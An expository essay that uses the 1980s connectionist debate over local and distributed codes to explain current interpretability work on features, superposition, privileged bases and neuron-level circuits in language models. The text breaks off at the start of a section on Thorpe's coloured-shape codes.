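# Local and distributed representation: what the connectionist debate teaches the search for features in deep networks

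## Local codes, distributed codes and features

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, which pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. The activity of these units represents whatever the network deals with, such as words, faces or letters, and there are two classic ways to arrange this. A local code gives each thing its own unit, while a distributed code gives each thing a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in the patterns of many things. In the 1980s, connectionists (psychologists and computer scientists who used such networks as models of the mind) began a long argument over which kind of code brains and networks use. The argument has returned with deep networks, the many-layered networks behind present-day language models. Researchers can read the output of every unit in a deep network but cannot say what the output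 of most units means, so they look for meaningful patterns across units, which they call "features". Researchers have not settled how far a feature is a distributed code and how far it is a local code under another description.

### Units, vectors and directions

In a layer of three units, each unit outputs one number for a given input. The list of these numbers, such as (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), is the layer's activation vector. This vector is a point in a space with three axes, one per unit. A layer with thousands of units has a space with thousands of axes, but the geometry works the same way.

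A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of relative activity. The vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (1.2, 1.6, 0) differ in length but share a direction, because in both unit 2 is a third more active than unit 1 and unit 3 is inactive. One finds how much of a direction an activation vector contains by multiplying the two lists unit by unit and adding the products. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has length one, and for the vector (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) the sum is 0.72 + 1.28 + 0, which is 2. A single unit also corresponds to a direction, which for unit 3 is (0, 0, 1). A local code is therefore the special case in which the meaningful directions run along the axes.

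Let the three units represent a cat, a dog and a horse. In a local code, the cat is (1, 0, 0), the dog (0, 1, 0) and the horse (0, 0, 1). In one distributed code, the cat is (1, 1, 0), the dog (1, 0, 1) and the horse (0, 1, 1). Unit 1 is then active for both the cat and the dog, so an observer who sees only unit 1 cannot tell which is present.

### What makes a code local

The standard definitions come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter in the books that launched connectionism as a movement. A representation is local if the network uses one computing element for each entity. It is distributed if each entity is represented by a pattern over many elements and each element helps to represent many entities. In their account, different modules of the brain handle different kinds of thing, and the distributed patterns occur within a module rather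 than across the whole brain.

Whether a code is local or distributed depends on which entities it is taken to represent. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, illustrate this with a well-known model of reading that has separate layers for pen strokes, letters and words. The letter layer has one unit for each letter in each position, so it is local for letters. But the word "time" activates four letter units, each of which is also used for other words, so the same layer is distributed for words. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, imagine a network with one unit per letter, in which one letter activates one unit and two letters activate two. If codes are classified by the number of active units, adding the second letter changes the code from local to distributed, although the network itself hasn't changed.

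The defenders of local codes, chiefly the psychologists Mike Page and Jeffrey Bowers, were stricter about what a unit must do but allowed more variety in the other units. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, calls a model localist if it contains local representations, even if it also contains distributed ones. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, restates the condition as requiring at least one unit that responds maximally to each familiar item of the relevant kind, such as each known face. Several units may respond maximally to the same item, and a unit may respond more weakly to other things. Page's example is a cell that stands only for a great-aunt, though it would also respond quite strongly to a picture of Page's grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks.

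Bowers drew the same distinction in a 2009 article defending the "grandmother cell", the nickname for a neuron that stands for one familiar person or thing. On this view, a grandmother cell codes for only one thing but may respond to several. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers adds that recognition occurs when the neuron's activity passes a threshold, and that the theory applies only to familiar categories.

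Plaut and McClelland objected that Bowers had never defined "codes for". The most sensible reading they could find was that the phrase refers to where the network stores its knowledge. Removing the unit for "time" from the reading model means it no longer recognizes "time" as a word, even though the letter units respond as before. That is a claim about connections, and recordings of activity do not settle it. They also asked what counts as one thing. Nobody has a neuron for a piece of toast eaten once, and a unit for toast in general loses distinctions that matter in some contexts, such as the kind of bread or what is spread on it. Bowers replied that a particular tulip needs its own unit only if the person can tell it from other tulips. This answers the objection that there are too few neurons, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about lost distinctions, because someone still has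 to specify which classes a brain or a network treats as familiar.

### Sparse is not the same as selective

Sparsity concerns how few units are active for one input, and selectivity concerns how few inputs activate one unit. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) arranges codes by the fraction of units active at once. A computer keyboard, with one key per letter, is a local code. The binary ASCII code, with about half of its bits on, is dense, and codes with a low fraction of active units are sparse. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) reproduces a later table by Földiák that gives both measures for ten invented stimuli and ten on-off units. Lower values mean a sparser representation or a more selective unit.

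| Stimulus | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | u5 | u6 | u7 | u8 | u9 | u10 | Share of units active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | .2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | .4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | .2 |
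| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | .2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | .5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | .2 |
| Share of stimuli that activate the unit | .3 | .1 | .3 | .1 | .4 | .2 | .1 | .2 | .5 | .2 | mean .24 |

Stimulus 4 has the sparsest representation possible, a single active unit, u5. Anyone who looked only at that row would take it for a local code. But u5 is also active for stimuli 1, 5 and 9, so its activity does not identify stimulus 4. With stimulus 3 it is the other way round: two units are active, which is less sparse, and either of them is enough to identify the stimulus, because neither responds to anything else. (As a code the table is not much good, since stimuli 2 and 8 have the same pattern, and so do 6 and 10.)

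Over the whole table the two averages must agree, because both count the same ones. A code can still be sparse throughout and yet unselective, because a small share of a very large number of things is still many things. Plaut and McClelland cite an estimate that in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, about two neurons in a thousand respond to any one familiar thing, yet each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 different things. Bowers had suggested that these stimuli might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that the estimate concerns distinct stimuli, and that Bowers's reading would leave room for at most 500 possible stimuli in all, which is far too few.

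Neither measure shows whether the things that activate a unit are related. Plaut and McClelland call a unit "multiplex" if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and note that a sparse code can be highly multiplex. In the rat hippocampus, for example, the same neuron can mark quite different places in two very similar environments. Deep network researchers now use "polysemantic" for much the same property, and "monosemantic" for a unit that responds to one kind of thing.

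### What the two sides claimed

The case for distributed codes rested on generalization and efficiency. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections from all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's expectations about gorillas shift too, with no further mechanism. In a local code, only the chimpanzee unit's connections change, and the modeller has to add something, such as activity that spreads between related units. Distributed codes also use units more efficiently. In a local code, *N* on-off units can represent only *N* things, but the same units have 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible patterns. Broadly tuned units can even represent a position more accurately than narrowly tuned ones, a result known as coarse coding. A distributed code can also represent a new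 concept without a spare unit that already has suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues calculate that among a million units, each with ten thousand random connections, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a given set is one in a million.

Localists replied that local codes are easier to interpret, allow faster learning and can represent several items at once. One can interpret a unit in a local code by itself, but in a distributed code, as Simon Thorpe put it in a 1995 passage that Martin quotes, one also needs to know the state of the other units. *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), a commentary on Page's article, treats this ease of interpretation as more important than any of the computational advantages Page had listed. Földiák notes that a network can associate an output with a locally coded item in a single trial without disturbing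 what it learned before. With a dense code, learning is slow and new associations interfere with old ones. A local code can also represent any number of items at once, while a dense code can represent only one without the patterns interfering with each other. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, argue from simulations of short-term memory that the need to keep several words active pushes networks towards local codes.

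The benefits and drawbacks of distributed codes largely come from the same property, the overlap between patterns. Overlap lets a network apply what it learns about chimpanzees to gorillas, but it also lets new learning damage old learning. Hinton and colleagues note that unwanted generalization is called interference. Földiák favoured sparse codes as a compromise. Advocates of local and distributed codes also disagreed less than their slogans suggested. Plaut and McClelland deny that dense, unreadable codes were ever a core claim of connectionism. On their account, a network learns whatever code its task requires, denser where similar inputs need similar outputs and sparser where they do not.

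### Features as directions

Many units in trained deep networks are polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this can happen because the architecture fixes the axes, while training determines which directions carry meaning, and those directions need not line up with the axes. A single axis can then overlap with several meaningful directions. If so, it makes sense to look for the directions themselves.

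This search rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits both the wording and the popularity of the phrase to work that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. The survey describes "feature" as hard to define and uses it for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. This loose definition brings back the old difficulty with "local", since what researchers find depends in part on what they chose to look for.

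The hypothesis has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a layer has *d* units and the input has *m* features, with strengths *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>m</sub>. Each feature has its own fixed vector *a*<sub>i</sub> of *d* numbers, and the activation vector is the weighted sum

*x* = *z*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>*a*<sub>m</sub>.

The three-unit vector from earlier, (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), fits this form because it equals 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) plus 0.5 × (0, 0, 1), so one feature is present with strength 2 and another with strength 0.5. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation in this sense from linear accessibility, which means that each strength can be recovered by a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Linear representation concerns how the layer composes its vector, and it does not guarantee that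 the strengths can be read from the vector in this way. Both properties hold in the example because the two directions are at right angles.

The hypothesis can be applied to every feature in a network or only to some. The stronger version looks doubtful, because *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single line. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), most arguments about how networks store features depend only on the weaker claim that the hypothesis holds for the particular features under study.

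### Three uses of "superposition"

Three literatures use the word "superposition" for different things, which has caused a good deal of confusion. In the early 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder defined distributed representation by it. In his sense, a network represents items in superposition if it uses the same resources to represent all of them and no part belongs to one item alone. The memories that Hinton and colleagues describe are superposed in this sense, because every connection strength helps to store many patterns and no memory has its own location.

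Christoph von der Malsburg's "superposition catastrophe", which Bowers and colleagues take up, is the ambiguity that can arise when several patterns are active at once. In the distributed code for cat, dog and horse, where each unit is either on or off, any two of the animals together switch on all three units, so (1, 1, 1) doesn't show which pair is present. If each unit's outputs for the two animals were added instead, the pairs could be told apart in this small case, because the three sums differ.

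In current work on deep networks, "superposition" means that a layer stores more features than it has units. Three units allow only three directions at right angles to each other, so the direction for a fourth feature must partly overlap with at least one of the others. Reading one feature then picks up a false signal from another, which is called crosstalk. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation.

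Here, "distributed code" has van Gelder's sense, "superposition catastrophe" has von der Malsburg's, and "feature superposition" means storing more features than there are units. The distinctions matter because these phenomena do not always occur together. The code for cat, dog and horse has no more items than units, so it involves no feature superposition, but on-off units still run into the superposition catastrophe. Units can also be polysemantic without feature superposition. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, if features at right angles to each other are all rotated together away from the axes, the units become polysemantic, but the features do not increase in number or begin to overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that feature superposition is the cause. To establish that, one has to show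 that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has units.

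## When individual units are a special set of axes

A layer's activity can be described unit by unit or by the coordinates of the same activation vector on any rotated set of axes. A code that is distributed over the units can be local on the rotated axes. Whether the units are a special set of axes depends on what the network does with the vector next and on how training shaped the network.

### Patterns as axes

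The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out the simplest case in 1986, in a chapter of the same books in which Hinton and colleagues defined local and distributed codes. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky (1990) summarize the result in *Harmonic Grammar*. Every network that uses distributed, superposed patterns has a counterpart that uses local representations and describes the original network at a higher level. A "rotation of the coordinates" turns the first network into the second. The new axes lie along the meaningful patterns, and the variables are the strengths of those patterns instead of the outputs of units.

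This works exactly in a linear network, where each unit's next output is a weighted sum of the present outputs. Suppose a network has two units, and each keeps 0.7 of its own output and receives 0.2 of the other's. Let one meaningful pattern be (1, 1) and the other (1, −1). Outputs of (3, 1) are twice the first pattern plus once the second. One step later the outputs are (2.3, 1.3), which is 1.8 times the first pattern plus 0.5 times the second. At every step, the first pattern keeps 0.9 of its strength and the second keeps 0.5, whatever the starting outputs. A second network could therefore have one unit for each pattern, with each unit connected only to itself, by weights of 0.9 and 0.5. That network has a local code for the patterns and can be used to predict everything the first network will do.

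In general, let *x* be the activation vector and *W* the matrix of connection weights, so that the next vector is *Wx*. Put the patterns in the columns of a matrix *P* and their strengths in a list *z*, so that *x* = *Pz*. The next list of strengths is then

*P*<sup>−1</sup>*WPz*.

This rule has the same form as the first one, with a different weight matrix, so the behaviour of a linear network gives no reason to prefer the units to the patterns as axes. The argument requires as many independent patterns as units. With more patterns than units, as in the overcomplete dictionaries of later sections, *P* has no inverse and the strengths are no longer just a change of axes.

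In most networks, each unit applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose the same two units start at (4, −2), so that the pattern strengths are 1 and 3. The weighted sums are (2.4, −0.6), with pattern strengths of 0.9 and 1.5. The ReLU changes the vector to (2.4, 0), which raises the first strength to 1.2 and lowers the second to 1.2. Two pattern units that each applied a ReLU to their own total would have left 0.9 and 1.5 unchanged, since both are positive. The network can still be described correctly in terms of patterns, but each pattern unit's output would then depend on the other's total as well as its own, so the description is no longer of a network of the same kind.

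Legendre and colleagues accept this limitation and treat the higher-level description as approximate and incomplete. They use a quantity called harmony, which many connectionist networks increase with every update. Harmony is a sum of products of pairs of activities, so one can rewrite it exactly in terms of pattern strengths, even when one can't do the same for the network's individual steps. They applied this approach to French intransitive verbs, fitting the constants of the higher-level network directly to judgements of which sentences are acceptable. The higher-level network was right on all but two of 760 sentence types. This is good evidence that a local description can be useful, but weaker evidence for the distributed network underneath, because they only partly specified that network and never simulated it.

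### Swapping units and swapping directions

The choice of axes can also change the result of an experiment on a network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a tiny network that computes AND. Its two inputs are each 1 for true or 0 for false, and it outputs "true" only if both are true. Hidden unit 1 outputs 0.94 times the first input minus 0.34 times the second, and hidden unit 2 outputs 0.34 times the first plus 0.94 times the second. These numbers are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden vector is the input vector rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds the two hidden outputs, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero.

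| Inputs | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Sum minus 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

All four answers are correct, but a researcher may also want to know whether the network computes them the way a programmer's code would, with one internal variable for each input. To find out, the researcher runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, copies part of the hidden layer from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the answer changes as the program's answer would. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and others call it activation patching.

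When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying unit 1's value from the source into the base makes the hidden outputs 0.60 and 0.94. They add up to 1.54, which is less than 1.8, so the answer stays "false". If unit 1 held the first input, the copy would have turned the base into (1, 1) and the answer would have become "true". Unit 1 output only 0.60 in the source run because it also subtracts part of the second input.

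If we turn the axes to undo the 20-degree rotation, the new coordinates are exactly the two inputs. The first is 0.94 times unit 1 plus 0.34 times unit 2. Copying this coordinate from the source changes the base from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Back on the unit axes, the hidden outputs are 0.60 and 1.28, and the network returns "true", as the program does.

The failure on the unit axes is easy to miss, because copying unit 1 gives the wrong answer in only this one of the sixteen combinations of base and source. A researcher who tried a few swaps could easily conclude that unit 1 holds the first input. Finding the failure could just as easily lead the researcher to conclude that the network has no separate variables at all. Geiger and colleagues call that conclusion spurious, because the hidden layer is linear and its units are an arbitrary choice of axes.

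### Searching for the right rotation

Distributed alignment search is a method for finding the right rotation in a trained network, where it is not obvious from the weights as it is in the AND network. The researcher first writes a simple program for the task, with named intermediate variables, and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable. The method starts from some rotation of that layer. It runs the network on base and source inputs, rotates the hidden vectors, copies the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotates back, and lets the network finish. It then compares the network's answer with the program's answer after the same swap, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the disagreement. The network's weights stay fixed. The final score is the share of swaps in which the network and program agree.

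Geiger and colleagues call earlier methods of this kind "localist" because they assume that each variable in the program has its own group of units, with no overlap between groups. This is a looser use of the word than Page's, which requires single units. By this looser definition, a variable spread over fifty units would count as localist as long as no other variable used those units. Geiger and colleagues reject the assumption that variables never share units, and they trace their alternative to Smolensky and the other connectionists of 1986.

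Their first test was a task from psychology in which the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They trained a three-layer ReLU network to solve it perfectly and tested whether the network computes two intermediate facts, one for whether each pair matches. With 16 hidden units and an intervention size of 8, the learned rotation in the first layer scored 1.00. A search over groups of neighbouring units scored 0.60, and the unit-aligned solution closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. The search over groups had therefore missed a better assignment of units, but even that one scored well below 1.00. In the third layer, no rotation did better than chance, so the two facts are available as directions only early in the network.

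The method can also test what a direction contains. In the equality network, Geiger and colleagues looked for the identity of the first object inside the directions for "the first pair matches" and scored about 0.51, no better than guessing. These directions appear to hold the relation without the objects. In BERT, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, they found directions that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". But those directions split almost perfectly into one part for each word. The model had stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them.

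Each of these scores is the best of three runs, measured on the same data the search used to learn its rotations. Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. It did no better than chance in small networks, but it found rotations that scored above chance in networks whose hidden layers were far larger than the input. A flexible enough search can find structure that training did not create, an objection that a later section discusses.

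### What makes a basis privileged

A set of axes is a privileged basis if the network's computation or training treats it differently from a rotated set. A ReLU layer has one. The vector (1, 1) passes through a ReLU unchanged. Rotating it by 90 degrees first gives (−1, 1), which the ReLU changes to (0, 1), and rotating that back gives (1, 0) instead of (1, 1). One can reorder the units, or double a unit's output and halve the weights applied to it, without changing what the network computes, but one cannot mix units.

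The residual stream of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, should have no such basis. It is a long vector that runs through the whole model. Each layer reads from it by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another matrix. If we rotate the stream, build the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it, and build the same rotation into every matrix that writes to it, the model computes exactly the same thing. No unit applies its own function to a coordinate of the stream, so the coordinates should be as arbitrary as the hidden units of the AND network.

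In practice, some individual coordinates of the residual stream do stand out. The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. If a large feature lay in a random direction, each coordinate would carry about 1/√*d* of its size, where *d* is the number of coordinates. Their 200-million-parameter model had 1,280 coordinates, so each would carry less than 3%. Yet in a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, a threshold that picks out extreme values.

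Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis, a measure that needs no threshold and describes how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values. It is 3 for numbers drawn from a bell curve, and close to 1,280 for a list of 1,280 numbers of which all but one are zero. If features lie in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve. Elhage and colleagues measured values far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors. A high value reveals a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out.

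They then tested possible causes of the extreme values. The usual normalization step between layers depends slightly on the coordinates, because it subtracts their mean and scales each one separately. A version without these two operations performed just as well and still produced the extreme values. Another possible cause was rounding error, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. But rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its performance, and models built with random rotations from the start also trained normally.

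The extreme values seem to build up when many layers work on the same axes. The best clue came from comparing two of these rotated models. In one, every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same random rotation, so the layers shared one set of axes for their computation and the stream had another. The extreme values appeared on the layers' shared axes, and the stream itself had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the other model, each layer had its own rotation, and the extreme values nearly vanished.

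The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, so rotating the problem rotates the steps with it. Adam divides the change to each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. On its first step, a gradient of (1, 0) produces a move of one step along the first axis. If that gradient is rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71), Adam moves a full step along both axes, which is a longer move overall. So Adam's behaviour depends on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. Elhage and colleagues reached this explanation by elimination and called it provisional, but later work supports it. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, identified optimizers like Adam as the main cause and built a variant that rotates the gradients before it normalizes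 them. Together with a change to the attention mechanism, this variant reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1.

The architecture can thus privilege a basis, as in a ReLU layer, but so can the training procedure alone. If only training privileges the basis, we learn little about what its coordinates mean. The models with built-in rotations had no extreme values in the stream and performed as well as the ordinary one, so Elhage and colleagues regard the special coordinates as an unnecessary side effect of training.

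### Rotating an image network

None of this establishes that units on privileged axes are easier to interpret than other directions, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested that in *Network Dissection*. They used a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an early deep network for images, which they had trained to recognize scenes. For each unit, they marked where it was most active in each of a large set of images and compared those areas with the objects, parts, materials, textures and colours that people had labelled there. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its active areas overlapped enough with the areas labelled with that concept. They then randomly rotated the 256 outputs and repeated the measurement on the new axes.

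In the rotated layer, 80% fewer distinct concepts had their own detector. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. A rotation loses no information, and a following layer could undo it, so the drop cannot be due to a worse representation. If the units had been no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of units, the number should have stayed about the same.

This is strong evidence that training had aligned some of the meaning with the units, as one would expect in a layer with a ReLU. But the criterion for a detector was lenient. An overlap of just over 4% of the combined area was enough, so a detector could also respond to many other things. The experiment also compared the units only with random directions. A rotation chosen to make the layer readable, as distributed alignment search chooses one to match a program, might have done better, so the experiment rules out the idea that all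 axes are equal without showing that the units are the best ones.

### Circuits through plain neurons

By the early 2020s, most researchers studying language models had given up on individual units. To trace a circuit, the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which express activation vectors in terms of a large learned dictionary of directions. In the comparisons that supported this choice, circuits made of dictionary features were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that those comparisons used the wrong neurons.

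Each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which expands its input vector into a longer list of units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and compresses the list with a final matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Because the function acts on each unit separately, the units before the final matrix form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture favours their axes over others. Earlier studies took the compressed output as their "neurons", but the architecture favours no particular set of axes there.

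Arora and colleagues tested both on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and fixed everything else at its average activity. With a good circuit, the preference survives when everything else is fixed and disappears when the circuit itself is fixed. Circuits made of the units before the final matrix were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the compressed outputs. The two lists also differ in length (14,336 numbers per layer against 4,096), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rotation, but a longer list does not by itself explain why so few entries are enough.

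Whether neurons give circuits as small as dictionary features do depends on how one estimates their contributions. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the model's sensitivity over a series of intermediate activity levels. With this method, dictionary features still gave somewhat smaller circuits. The gap closed with relevance patching, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass through the network. About 200 neurons were then enough for a nearly perfect circuit. Results on two of Google's Gemma 2 models were similar. The apparent advantage of dictionary features in circuit size therefore came partly from which neurons were chosen and partly from how they were scored.

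Arora and colleagues also traced a chain of reasoning in which the model, asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons. From these they selected by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Raising or lowering the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one particular neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

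A circuit could be small for every sentence and still differ from one sentence to the next. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. For each example they kept the 10% of neurons with the highest scores. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. When the circuits were built from whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of neurons, the figure was between 78% and 89%, depending on the scoring method.

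The few recurring neurons did matter, however, mostly for their own task. Removing them lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did. For whole heads and blocks, the difference was at most about 5 points, because nearly every task relied on the same ones. But on one task, in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something, removing the recurring neurons changed nothing.

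These findings are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues, who used sentences built from four fixed templates. They ranked neurons by average contribution over 300 training pairs, which favours neurons that recur. Li and Subramani used more varied tasks and scored every example separately. Their results also depend on the scoring method, since their two methods picked largely different neurons for the same task.

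Li and Subramani tested dictionary features in only one model, Gemma 2 2B. Circuits of SAE features recurred only slightly more consistently across examples than circuits of neurons, and were about equally specific to their task. The difference in damage was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. This result is preliminary, but together with the work on agreement it weakens one argument for leaving the unit axes. Researchers do not need a learned dictionary to find small, causally important sets of parts, though they may still need one to understand what the parts represent.

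### Special axes with mixed meanings

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the units, but does not guarantee it. For example, a layer could check whether two numbers, *w* and *x*, are equal by having unit 1 output ReLU(*w* − *x*) and unit 2 output ReLU(*x* − *w*). At most one unit is active at a time, and their sum is the distance between the numbers. The layer depends on its axes, because rotating the vector (*w* − *x*, *x* − *w*) before applying the ReLU would spoil the calculation. Yet neither unit alone represents "different", since each outputs zero for half of the unequal pairs. To detect any difference, the next layer must use the sum, which lies along the direction (1, 1), halfway between the two axes.

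Swaps show the same thing. Let the base be the equal pair (3, 3), for which both units output 0, and the source the unequal pair (1, 4), for which they output 0 and 3. Copying unit 1's output from the source to the base changes nothing. Copying the coordinate along (1, 1) changes the base vector to (1.5, 1.5), which sums to 3, so the next layer classifies the pair as different. Similarly, the network that Geiger and colleagues trained on matching pairs had ReLU units in its first layer, but the relation it computed still lay along directions that mixed them. Unit 1 is a good local code for a different entity, "*w* is larger".

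In the Texas circuit, which comes from a real language model, neurons are privileged axes with mixed meanings. The "Dallas" group includes one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. One neuron in the group that promotes the answer "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". These descriptions are automatic summaries and may be wrong in detail, but they suggest that the units do not each stand for one thing. The overlap of several broader responses picks out Dallas, which is how Hinton and colleagues said a distributed code works.

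## How a network holds more features than it has units

Hinton and colleagues argued that overlap like that of the Dallas neurons can make a code more exact and let it use fewer units, and they calculated the gain for simple features such as the position of a dot. Networks can save units in a related way by storing unrelated features in the same ones. Both methods require that only a few things are present at once, but the overlap between patterns serves a different purpose in each.

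### Coarse coding

Suppose a network has to represent the position of one dot in a square, using units that are either on or off. A local code divides the square into small zones that do not overlap and gives each zone its own unit. With 1,000 units the grid is about 32 by 32, so a dot that crosses the square passes through about 32 distinguishable positions. In coarse coding, the zones are larger, overlapping circles. Each unit is on whenever the dot is inside its zone, and the set of active units gives the position.

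Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by the number of different codes that occur as the dot moves a standard distance in a straight line. The code changes when the dot enters or leaves a zone, so it changes twice for every zone on the dot's path. A zone is on the path if its centre lies within one radius of it. If the square has sides 1 long and the zones have a radius of 0.05, those centres lie in a strip 0.1 wide. About 100 of 1,000 randomly placed centres fall in that strip, so the code changes about 200 times. With a radius of 0.1, it changes about 400 times.

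The same reasoning works for features with more dimensions. Let there be *n* units with zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions. The centres within one radius of the path now fill a cylinder of fixed length, whose cross-section has *k* − 1 dimensions. The volume of the cylinder therefore grows as *r*<sup>*k*−1</sup>, and

accuracy ∝ *n* × *r*<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

Hinton and colleagues count six numbers needed to specify a short edge in three-dimensional space. With six dimensions, doubling the radius of the zones multiplies the accuracy by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. The accuracy of a local code grows only with the sixth root of the number of units, so a million units would distinguish ten values along each dimension.

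Broad tuning helps because each unit is on more often and so conveys more information. A unit that is on half the time conveys one bit, while a unit that is on for one input in a hundred conveys about 0.08 bits. This is also why coarse coding fails when features are not sparse. If many dots are present at once, each zone contains several of them, and the active units no longer show which combination is there. As a rule of thumb, a zone should be about as wide as the distance between dots that are present at the same time. Coarse coding can only make things worse if a local code would already have half its units on.

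The other limit is on how the network can respond to similar features. If the effect of a pattern is the sum of the effects of its active units, two neighbouring dots must have similar effects, because they activate nearly the same units. Coarse coding is therefore useful only where the right response to a feature is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues thought this was nearly always true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale. It is not true of naming people, because two people with very similar faces can have quite different names.

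### Thorpe's coloured shapes

Dots have obvious neighbours, but for most things a person or a training process has to determine which ones share units. In 1989 Simon Thorpe compared several codes for sixteen stimuli, four shapes in each of four colours. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah returned to these examples in an informal 2023 note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*.

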